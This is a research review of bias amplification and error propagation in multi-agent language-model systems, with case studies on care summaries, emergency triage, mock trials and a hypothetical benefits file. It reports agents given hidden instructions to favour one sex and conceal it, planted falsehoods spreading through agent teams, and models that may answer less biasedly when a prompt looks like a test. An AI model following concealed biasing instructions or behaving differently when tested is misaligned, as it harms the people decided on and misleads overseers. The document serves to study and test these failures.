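When k is well below 1, the group exaggerates its members' preference only slightly. When k is well above 1, nearly all the agents end up on the same side, even though each began almost undecided. In teams of three to ten agents, chance makes the change between these outcomes gradual, with no sharp jump at k = 1.

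Okawa tested the prediction on eleven models. In one task, the agents had to divide two sets of duties, such as security and catering, between a woman's name and a man's name. There was no right answer, so any agreement reflected bias. A weak preference became nearly unanimous within a few rounds at low temperatures, but mostly did not at higher ones. Groups that built share portfolios or judged chatbot answers behaved similarly. At a temperature of 0.1, they settled on a biased answer within one or two rounds. Low temperatures also made their decisions worse.

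Models differ a good deal in how readily they conform. Okawa estimated conformity from the record of each discussion and found that DeepSeek's model conformed most, while the GPT models tended slightly to disagree. This may be one reason why the same arrangement of agents amplifies bias with one model and not with another.

If a public body raises the temperature, two people with identical files could get different answers. Showing each agent fewer of the other agents' answers also lowers k, without making any single agent more erratic.

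A few stubborn agents can have a similar effect to a shared preference. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 agents discuss policy questions for ten rounds and rate their agreement on a five-point scale. Some agents held an extreme view and never changed it. With four such agents, the rest moved an average of 0.68 points towards that view on AI regulation, and with ten they moved 1.49 points. A standard formula for how opinions spread predicted only 0.25 and 0.47. However, Berjawi and colleagues set the formula so that each agent's starting opinion always counted for half of its current one, which keeps the predicted shifts small.

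The agents also had leanings of their own. When no agent was stubborn, they moved 0.66 points towards supporting vaccine mandates. Berjawi and colleagues used one small Llama model, so the sizes of these shifts may differ in other models. The agents took up the stubborn minority's wording even where their ratings had moved only moderately, so someone checking their discussions could overestimate how much they agreed.

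### Who sees whom, and on what terms

How agents are told to discuss a question can matter more than whether they discuss it. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave agents multiple-choice questions with two stereotyped answers and a correct one, which was always a version of "unknown". Four agents discussed each question under instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. In some runs, each agent represented a social group, and in the hardest version these were the groups the question was about.

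The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini avoided stereotyped answers on one of the three question sets. A team did so only if none of its four agents gave a stereotyped final answer.

| Setting | Agents represent the groups in question | Agents represent no group |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 86% | 93% |
| Four agents cooperating | 84% | 93% |
| Four agents debating | 78% | 93% |
| Four agents competing | 27% | 87% |

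Competition between rival groups did by far the most damage. The agents defended their own side and made increasingly extreme claims. Without group identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference to this model, but two smaller models still did somewhat worse in a team.

Teams are more likely than single agents to fail this measure, because a team fails if any of its four agents does. If four agents each avoided stereotypes 86% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all four would do so only 56% of the time. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so a team's expected score is somewhere between 56% and 86%. The cooperating and debating teams scored within that range. Only the competing team, at 27%, scored clearly lower than its members' individual failures would explain.

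A public body might build one agent to argue for a claimant and another to argue against them. Nguyen and colleagues' results are a reason to test that design with particular care, even though a public body is unlikely to tell its agents to speak for rival ethnic groups.

Teams showed less bias when each agent saw less of what the others had written. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, teams of five agents running on Llama 3.1 70B avoided stereotypes 71% of the time when all the agents saw one another's answers, and 84% of the time when they were arranged in a chain and saw only their neighbours' answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 82% to 87%. Li and colleagues found that bias grew less when each agent saw only the previous agent's output than when it saw the whole history. Both results fit Okawa's model, in which the influence on an agent grows with the number of others it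 can see.

New stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first round of discussion. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, found the same timing among agents that debated the quality of AI-written answers. Bias rose sharply after the first exchange and then stayed high. The biases they studied, such as favouring longer answers, did not involve race or sex, but the similar timing suggests that shortening a discussion from five rounds to two would do little to reduce bias. An agency would do better to store each agent's answer before the agents see one another's, so that it can compare the team's decision with their initial answers.

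Adding agents without the bias in question helped in several studies. Ma and colleagues reduced bias in debates by including an agent corrected for it. The same agent was less useful when one judge reviewed the others' verdicts, an arrangement that already resisted bias better. Nguyen and colleagues secretly instructed some agents to favour or disadvantage a group, and found that adding agents with no group identity protected the team better than warnings to be careful.

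The evidence on mixing different models is less clear. In Okawa's tests, biased agreement was weaker in teams that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek than in teams of three copies of one model. In Li and colleagues' network, the mixed team's results fell between those of the two single-model teams. This suggests that mixing models can protect an agency that would otherwise have chosen the worse one, but may still do less well than using the better one alone.

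### Planted bias and a conventional predictor

Instructions can also bias agents, whether they come from a careless manager or from someone who has tampered with the system. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the effect of such instructions would spread. The agents predicted from school records which students would fail a course. Some had a hidden instruction to be more lenient towards women, or towards men, in borderline cases and not to mention it.

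Wu and colleagues measured the effect with a score they call Favor Bias Strength:

FBS = (fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's predicted failure rate)

Each change is measured against the same system without the planted instruction. If the system predicts failure for 30% of women and 30% of men without the instruction, and for 20% of women and 35% of men with it, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The score measures only the instruction's effect, not any bias the system already had, so a system that was badly skewed from the start could score 0.

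One experiment compared a single agent with two kinds of team. In the two-agent team, one agent described patterns in the data and the other made predictions. The three-agent team added a judge and a conventional statistical model trained on past records. If the statistical model and the predicting agent agreed on pass or fail, the system used the statistical model's estimate; otherwise, the judge decided.

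The conventional statistical predictor helped much more when only one agent was compromised than when all were. When only the predicting agent was instructed to favour women, the average score over five models on the mathematics records fell from 0.205 in the two-agent team to 0.054 in the three-agent team, a reduction of 74%. When every agent had the instruction, the average fell from 0.225 to 0.157, a reduction of 30%. The biased predicting agent disagreed with the statistical predictor more often, and those cases went to a judge with the same bias.

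A predictor of this kind protects against new bias in the agents, but it can reproduce bias already in the records it was trained on. If a police force trained one on Oakland's skewed arrest data, it would pull the agents back towards that skew, and this would count as a success under Favor Bias Strength.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that biased agents can do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does separately. The table shows whether this holds for the three-agent system on the mathematics records, with instructions to favour women.

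| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The joint effect of biasing every agent exceeds the sum of the separate effects for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, but not for the other three models. Only the Gemini 3 result is clear, because the other four have margins of error wide enough that they could be due to chance. On a second set of records, from Portuguese-language classes, the Gemini 3 result shrank to a joint effect of 0.140 against a sum of 0.113. Wu and colleagues describe the joint effect for the two-agent team as smaller than the sum. It is safer to conclude that biasing every agent usually does more harm than biasing any one of them, which is reason enough not to give a whole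 team the same unchecked instructions.

The effect of a biased instruction depended on the records as well as the model. When each of the five models worked as a single agent, an instruction to favour women had more effect than one to favour men on the mathematics records, but less on the Portuguese records. An agency that tested for tampering on one kind of record could easily underestimate its effect on another.

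### Small groups and very large ones

Most of these teams had between three and ten agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of increasing the number from two to many thousands. In their game, two agents at a time each pick one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game goes on until nearly all the agents use the same word.

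Running thousands of language models at once would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then simulated the groups from those probabilities. They checked that the simulations closely matched games between actual models.

Besides exaggerating their members' preferences, the groups sometimes formed new ones or reversed existing ones. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them tended to settle on "African". They did so in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models began with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but two settled on "her" and two on "his".

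Group size has this effect because luck matters less in a large group. With three agents, whichever word gets a couple of early matches usually wins. With a thousand, early luck averages out, and a slight bias in how the agents respond to their memories decides the result every time. The urn model of policing behaved similarly. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one model and word pair to around 10,000 for another.

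The game leaves out nearly everything that matters in an office, including a file, a right answer and a person whom the choice affects. It rewards agents only for agreeing. Flint and colleagues also tested only groups whose agents all ran on the same model. The percentages are therefore no guide to how a team would treat real claimants. They do show that the results of a test with three agents can look almost like a coin toss even when a thousand copies of the same agent would reach the same biased result every time.

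The relevant group size is the number of agents that influence one another, which may be much smaller than the number an agency runs. A thousand copies of an agent do not form a group in this sense if each handles one file and never reads the others' work. They might if each left notes in a shared case system, as the caseworker did in Mrs Hollis's file, and the others read those notes before writing their own.

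## Changing only the person: tests on care records, emergency cases and mock trials

In a counterfactual test, someone copies a file, changes one personal trait, runs both versions through the same system and compares the outputs. The test can reveal the kind of bias Mrs Hollis could not have found in her own file.

In her case, the tester would change "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he" on all 140 pages and leave every date, diagnosis and wage unchanged. Each version needs more than one run, because most language models' answers vary from run to run. Suppose the sentence about undeclared work appears in 12 of 20 summaries for Mrs Hollis and in 8 of 20 for Mr Hollis. If sex made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

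More runs would show only how the system treats the Hollis file. To find out whether it treats women differently in general, the tester needs many files. The smaller the gap the agency wants to detect, the more files the tester needs.

The usual standard for these tests is counterfactual fairness, which the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. For a record x, every possible output y should be equally likely whichever trait the person has:

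P(output = y | x, woman) = P(output = y | x, man)

### Summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran the test on real records from a London council, whose social workers wrote short descriptions of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and dropped any that would make no sense with the sex changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote the opposite-sex version of each description. Software then checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and words.

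That left 617 records. Four models summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths, producing 14,808 pairs of summaries (29,616 in total). The models only drafted the summaries, and no agent or official acted on them.

Llama 3's own summaries showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure. Summaries by Gemma, a Google model also released in 2024, differed by gender in many ways. The table shows how often some terms appeared.

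| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The overall gaps in health terms are small, at 5% and 8%, but the wording of individual summaries shows more clearly what changed. Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. One summary said an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same person was presented as a woman, the summary called her "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the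 woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

Software that scores the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary can work against the person it describes. A care manager who reads that a woman is coping may visit her later or approve fewer hours of care. Rickman expects face-to-face assessments to correct some of this, but thinks it optimistic to expect them to correct all of it. The study did not measure care decisions, so the effect on care is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

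Gemma had mostly left information out of women's summaries, as happened with page 96 of the Hollis file, and fabrication was rare. Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million possible ones, where a model had added a condition missing from the record.

The two older models tested, BART and T5, both from 2019, showed less consistent differences between men and women. BART ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" but left it out for an otherwise identical man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference isn't statistically significant, but Rickman points out that a single such sentence could still affect how a care professional acts.

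The Llama 3 and Gemma models tested were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and the portraits were much shorter than a full care file. The word counts are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A second test, on about 400 invented case notes, again found differences by sex in Gemma's output but none in Llama 3's. A council choosing between two similar products could therefore have introduced or avoided this bias without knowing, unless it had run a test like Rickman's.

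### Emergency cases

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, changed many more traits, including race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), citing the published abstract, reported that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than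 clinically indicated.

The effects varied greatly between questions. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases and 23 backgrounds. It measured how far each group's average score was from that of a patient with no label. Depending on the model, the average distance was 0.7% to 2.3% for triage (deciding how urgent a case is), 0.3% to 1.2% for tests and 2.2% to 25% for mental health assessment.

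One case in the earlier version was a 45-year-old who hurt their back lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment only when the patient had a label such as gay, bisexual or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed such cases thought no assessment was needed. But the label "heterosexual" had the same effect as the others in this case and in three of the paper's other four examples. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexual orientation at all, which a model might treat as a sign of another problem when the note is about a back injury. That can't be the whole explanation, since Omar and colleagues also found that the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

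They acknowledge that they did not measure how much the answers varied between identical runs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured this variation for one of the five models they tested. They took 9,346 records from a Boston emergency department and added invented first names, then made a second version of each record, changing the patient's sex and first name. The models rated each patient's urgency on the five-level scale that most American emergency departments use.

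| Model | Rating changed with sex and name | Rating changed with name, age and sex hidden | Woman less urgent, per case of man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treat the first column as evidence that all five models are sensitive to sex, because every figure is above the 5% they allowed for random variation. The second column casts doubt on this. Once the name, age and sex are removed, the two versions of a record should be identical, so any remaining changes should be random. Compared with those changes, Nemotron's 43.8% could be entirely noise. The comparison is rough, since a model's ratings may vary more when it has less information. But Young and Matthews measured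 repeat runs only for Gemini, whose ratings changed in just 0.4% of them. Gemini is also the model for which hiding the traits removed nearly all the changes.

The last column is better evidence of bias, because random changes should go equally often in both directions. DeepSeek changed its rating in 120 of 1,000 pairs. It rated the woman less urgent in about 82 of these and the man less urgent in about 38. When the traits were hidden, the ratio between these two counts fell to 1.00. An agency that looked only at how many ratings changed would have found DeepSeek and Mistral about equally biased.

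Telling the models to ignore demographics did not work reliably. DeepSeek's ratio barely moved, to 2.12, while the share of ratings that changed rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Hiding the traits worked well for Gemini, with little loss of accuracy, but a triage nurse can hardly avoid noticing a patient's age and sex. She also sees how the patient looks, walks and breathes, which the records leave out. Young and Matthews therefore say they tested ratings of written cases, not triage itself.

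Another 2026 test found no significant effect of race or sex. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and that advises patients without a clinician. They ran 60 cases in 16 versions each. The advice was less urgent than it should have been for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true difference could be anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, so the system could be fair or seriously biased. The tool also failed to send 52% of emergencies to hospital, whatever the patient's background, which may matter more in practice.

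Researchers can also use the counterfactual test to examine people's past decisions. In Bordeaux, researchers trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions in a hospital's records, then changed the patients' recorded sex. The model gave women a less severe rating about 2.1% more often, according to Young and Matthews. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) cautions that conclusions about bedside care would first need checks such as having clinicians re-rate cases without knowing the patient's sex.

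### When sex is medically relevant

A different answer for a woman is not always biased, because some illnesses are more common in one sex. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested such a case, in which the patient has blurred vision, morning nausea and a two-week headache that painkillers don't relieve. Wong gave the case to three models, 30 times each for every combination of age and sex. The table shows how often they sent a 25-year-old to the emergency room.

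| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% |

Every model gave 65-year-old men and women the same advice. The gap at 25 seems to come from the diagnosis. These symptoms suggest high pressure inside the skull, which can come from a tumour or from idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is five to nine times as common in women as in men. Claude mentioned IIH for every 25-year-old, but it nearly always listed a possible tumour for the men too.

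So the models had learned a true fact about young women. Wong objects that this fact should affect the diagnosis but not the urgency, since IIH can cause permanent blindness and the symptoms call for urgent examination whichever cause is more likely. The argument is medically plausible, but no clinicians rated the case, so the test can't show whether the rate for men or the rate for women was closer to good practice. Many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women also recommended prompt assessment. All 90 answers about 25-year-old women concerned one set of symptoms, so they can't show how the models would respond to chest pain.

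The assumption that any difference in the decision shows bias is open to dispute. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that sex can sometimes justify a different triage decision. They still treated every difference as bias, because the official triage guidelines contain no explicit rules based on sex or race. They varied both traits together in 2,280 versions of real emergency records and found that differences by sex were larger in some racial groups than in others, a pattern that a test changing only sex would average out.

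### Dialect and mock trials

Researchers can also test for bias without naming a trait. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used pairs of tweets that differed only in dialect. One version was in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and the other in standard American English ("I am so happy..."). The prompts never mentioned race.

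In one mock trial, Hofmann and colleagues told the models that the writer of a tweet was accused of an unspecified crime, with the tweet as the only evidence. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to "convicted" and "acquitted". The models favoured conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. In another trial, the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death for a writer who had committed first-degree murder. They chose death for 27.7% of the texts in African American English and 22.8% of those in standard English.

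These results are not forecasts of real verdicts. The models had to choose even when given a tweet about a bad dream, which is not evidence of anything. The models are also old, and the newest is a 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparison still isolates the effect of dialect well, and further tests showed that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar did not adequately explain the results.

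*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o real legal material and had it decide an appeal over a war crimes conviction. This repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, although it was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o disregarded it and applied the precedent correctly, as law students had done in the same experiment.

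On this one case, the model resisted an irrelevant influence better than professionals did. This doesn't contradict Hofmann's result, because the experiment tested sympathy rather than dialect and gave GPT-4o facts and law to work from. A cue like dialect may well matter most when a system has little other information. If so, the risk would be greatest when a file contains little evidence, such as a short benefit form in the applicant's own words, but neither experiment varied the amount of evidence.

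### Records and models that behave differently in a test

A model may give less biased answers when a prompt looks like a test for prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues did not study whether models can detect such tests, but their results are consistent with this. GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when they asked it about African Americans directly, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when they gave it only text in African American dialect. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, had improved the answers about the named group but left those about the dialect roughly unchanged.

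Finding no bias in tests on records that say "Black man" or "white man" therefore gives limited reassurance. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have safeguards against bias that general models lack. If those safeguards respond to an explicit mention of race, they might not respond to dialect. Testing with the cues that real files contain, such as names, addresses and ways of writing, is safer. Deleting the trait from the file has the same weakness, because other cues can remain. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that models react to signals in a record that don't reliably reflect how ill the patient is.

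Swapped records can also be unrealistic. A woman's medical history may be very unusual for a man, and a model could reasonably respond to that. Rickman therefore removed records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts. The remaining pairs are more realistic, but the test leaves out some of the people for whom sex matters most. Comparing the outputs for real women and real men with similar needs would include them, although researchers could never be sure that the needs were the same.

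### From a milder summary to a lower place in the queue

A biased sentence may not change a decision. If a council awards care hours by a fixed checklist, "unable to wash" and "requires assistance with washing" might earn the same points. But if an agent ranks applicants by comparing their summaries, that difference in wording could affect who gets help. This is an inference, since Rickman examined only the summaries and none of the other experiments ran such an agent.

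Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, with the same range of needs. The agent gives each summary a need score, and the scores follow a bell curve. Milder wording lowers women's average score by a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in any one summary. The council visits the people with the highest scores first.

| Applicants visited first | Share of men | Share of women | Men for each woman |
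|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 22.8% | 17.2% | 1.3 |
| Top 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| Top 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.7 |

The gap in wording matters more when visits are scarcer, because a small shift in a bell curve has its largest proportional effect at the ends. This also affects refusals. If the agent refused the lowest-scoring 5%, it would refuse 6% of women and 4% of men. A second agent that read the scores might widen the gap further, as some agent teams did.

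Wong's results show a similar pattern within a single answer. Claude's average severity scores stayed between 7 and 8 out of 10 for every age and sex, yet it sent nearly all the 25-year-old men to the emergency room and almost none of the 25-year-old women. It still diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 women aged 38, but sent all of them to the emergency room. The diagnosis made a large difference to emergency referrals at 25 but none at 38, apparently because the older patients were already well above Claude's threshold for an emergency.

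Researchers have barely looked for such effects in systems already in use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies of AI triage in real-world primary care. They reported that between 81% and 97.6% of decisions were safe, but none checked whether this share differed between social groups, although two had collected enough data to do so. A council could test whether its summaries affect care by running paired records through to the visiting list and counting how many people change position on it.

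## Experiments on false statements passed between agents

Rickman found hardly any invented conditions in the care summaries. But an agent that reads only a summary can't tell an invented condition from a real one. In a multi-agent system, several agents may then repeat the invented condition, and each repetition can look like further evidence.

In some experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents spread one another's errors, and in others they corrected more errors than they spread. All the experiments used test questions, invented cases or simulated office tasks, so no agent acted on a real person's file.

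### How one note becomes a confirmed fact

Suppose several agents handle Mrs Hollis's renewal. The first searches her file and reports "2021 note: working without declaring it (p. 31)", but misses the letter on page 96. The second summarises the search results as "The claimant has a history of undeclared work" and gives no page number. The third, which assesses the risk of fraud, reads the search results and the summary, finds that they match, and writes "undeclared work confirmed by two sources". It saves this line in a memory that all the agency's agents share. A year later Mrs Hollis applies for help with her rent, and another agent retrieves the line and uses it as a starting point.

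Both "sources" were the note on page 31. The agents had received no new information about Mrs Hollis, yet they had come to treat a caseworker's suspicion as a confirmed fact. If the summary had kept the page number, the third agent could have detected that both sources were the same note.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same process in general terms. Errors spread when agents treat one another's output as a premise, when repetition reinforces a claim, and when a shared memory stores unverified claims. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls the result false consensus only if acceptance of the error stays above a set threshold for several rounds. A shared memory makes false consensus more likely because an error stored there remains after the conversation in which another agent might have objected to it.

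### Ten steps at 99%

If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and none is corrected, the chance that the whole chain is right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

In 1,000 files, each step makes only about ten errors, but about 96 files end up with at least one.

Errors are rarely independent, because agents built on the same model tend to make mistakes on the same files. This can reduce the number of files a chain gets wrong. If all ten steps failed on the same ten of 1,000 files, the other 990 would have no errors. But shared errors are much harder to catch. If two agents each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 files and both are wrong about the same 100, comparing their answers won't reveal any of the errors.

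| | Errors unrelated | 80 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| They disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

Agreement between agents is strong evidence when their errors are unrelated, because it cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. When they mostly make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. An official who saw them agree on 96% of files might well be falsely reassured.

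Using two different models helps only partly, because they often make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Agents that read one another's answers can also conform to them, as they did in the bias experiments.

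A checker with its own sources can remove errors that the other agents share. In the Hollis case, it would search the file again for anything that contradicts the note, and could find page 96. It doesn't need a better model for this, although a different one would help if the first tends to overlook such letters. The checking agent planned for the German employment agency's pilot would work this way. If such a checker caught nine errors in ten and added none, the number of faulty files would fall from 96 to about ten.

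### One invented detail in a patient's notes

A falsehood can pass down a chain of agents only if one of them accepts it. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested how readily single models accept falsehoods by giving leading language models fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. Without a warning, the models routinely elaborated on the false detail and confidently explained conditions that don't exist, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Medical Economics (2025) put the rate at up to 83%. Adding a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate cut the errors nearly in half.

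Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that the newer GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The retest also showed no improvement in how much recommendations varied with patients' backgrounds. GPT-5 flagged every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels for mental health screening.

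The warning has a large enough effect that any hospital using such a model should try it. But a warned model might also treat unusual but true details as suspect, so the hospital would need to count both kinds of error. Made-up diseases are also fairly easy to catch, because a system that looked them up would find nothing, whereas the same check would miss a real drug that the patient never took.

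The same group later studied false recommendations in discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one of the researchers said that models can miss a fabricated recommendation and repeat it as standard care because the wording of a claim affects their output more than whether it is correct. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study.

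If wording matters that much, agents in a chain could make a falsehood more convincing as they pass it along. A hurried note with a question mark may read like official guidance after two agents have tidied it up. The clinical experiments did not test this, since each model read the planted text directly.

### How far a planted falsehood travels

In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tracked a false statement through whole teams of agents. Their 226 tasks came from software development, server management and data processing, and the teams varied in size and layout. Each task began with one false statement in one agent's background information. An AI judge then decided whether each later response endorsed the statement or relied on it.

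The false statement influenced 17.7% of later responses in teams running on GPT 4.1 mini, 20.7% with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell between Qwen and Llama. Only Llama differed clearly from the rest. All four are small models. Larger ones might be less affected, but GPT-5's result in the clinical test is a reason not to assume that.

In separate runs on Llama, Mazumder and colleagues varied how believable the false statement was and found that more believable statements tended to spread further, with a moderate correlation of 0.41 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is a problem for public bodies, whose files contain many believable errors, such as a wage that belongs to someone else with the same surname.

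The study also shows how a correction might get lost. In 232 tasks, one agent received an identifier, such as the name of a data source, that the others had to pass on word for word. With GPT 4.1 mini, the identifier travelled 96% to 100% of the possible distance when agents could send it directly to those who needed it. In teams where several branches fed into one agent, it travelled only 50% of the way on average. Across the four models, each handover was 1.6 to 5 times as likely to lose the identifier in these merging teams as in a simple chain. In many of the failures, the merging agent received the identifier from one branch but left it out of its combined answer.

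Three agents might each read a third of the Hollis file, with two finding references to undeclared work and the third finding the letter that withdraws the allegation. An agent that merges their reports and favours points found in more than one would keep the allegation and drop the letter. This is an inference, because Mazumder and colleagues tracked identifiers rather than corrections, but it suggests that an agency should test whether merged reports keep evidence from a single document that contradicts the others.

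### Chains that correct more than they spread

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that most errors shrank as they passed from one agent to the next. The team ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. Software split the answers into separate claims, compared them with reference facts and combined the result with an AI judge's assessment to produce a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

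When the team matched claims from one answer to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a false claim, and only 7.3% made one worse. Another 15.2% were deletions or overcorrections, in which an agent dropped or distorted a claim, sometimes a true one. The remaining 23% or so left the false claim unchanged.

In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. The published averages fit together only if each model always held the same place in the chain, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's overall average, for instance, matches the third agents' average to six decimal places. The score may therefore have fallen because the third agent repaired the earlier answers, which would support adding agents, or simply because LLaMA writes answers that score well on this measure. Running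 the same chains in reverse order would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, while a single agent scored 0.792. The chain seems to have removed some true material along with the false. An agent can avoid false statements by saying less, which may be harmless in an essay on photosynthesis but could leave out the only letter that clears a claimant.

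Retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents before answering, had the highest accuracy of any method in the comparison, at 0.798. Its hallucination score was 0.33, lower than the single agent's 0.42. These results were for well-documented topics, where the right material was available. If retrieval returns page 31 but misses page 96, the answer will match a document and still be wrong.

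### When a checking agent helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with several kinds of team in 260 set-ups. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and, in the main tests, up to four agents. All the set-ups had comparable computing budgets. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinating agent cross-checked the outputs, and in a third, the agents debated.

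The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Arrangement | All six task sets | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Separate agents, no checking | 37% | about 55% | 17% |
| Coordinator checks outputs | 46% | 63% | 28% |
| Agents debate | 48% | 61% | 33% |

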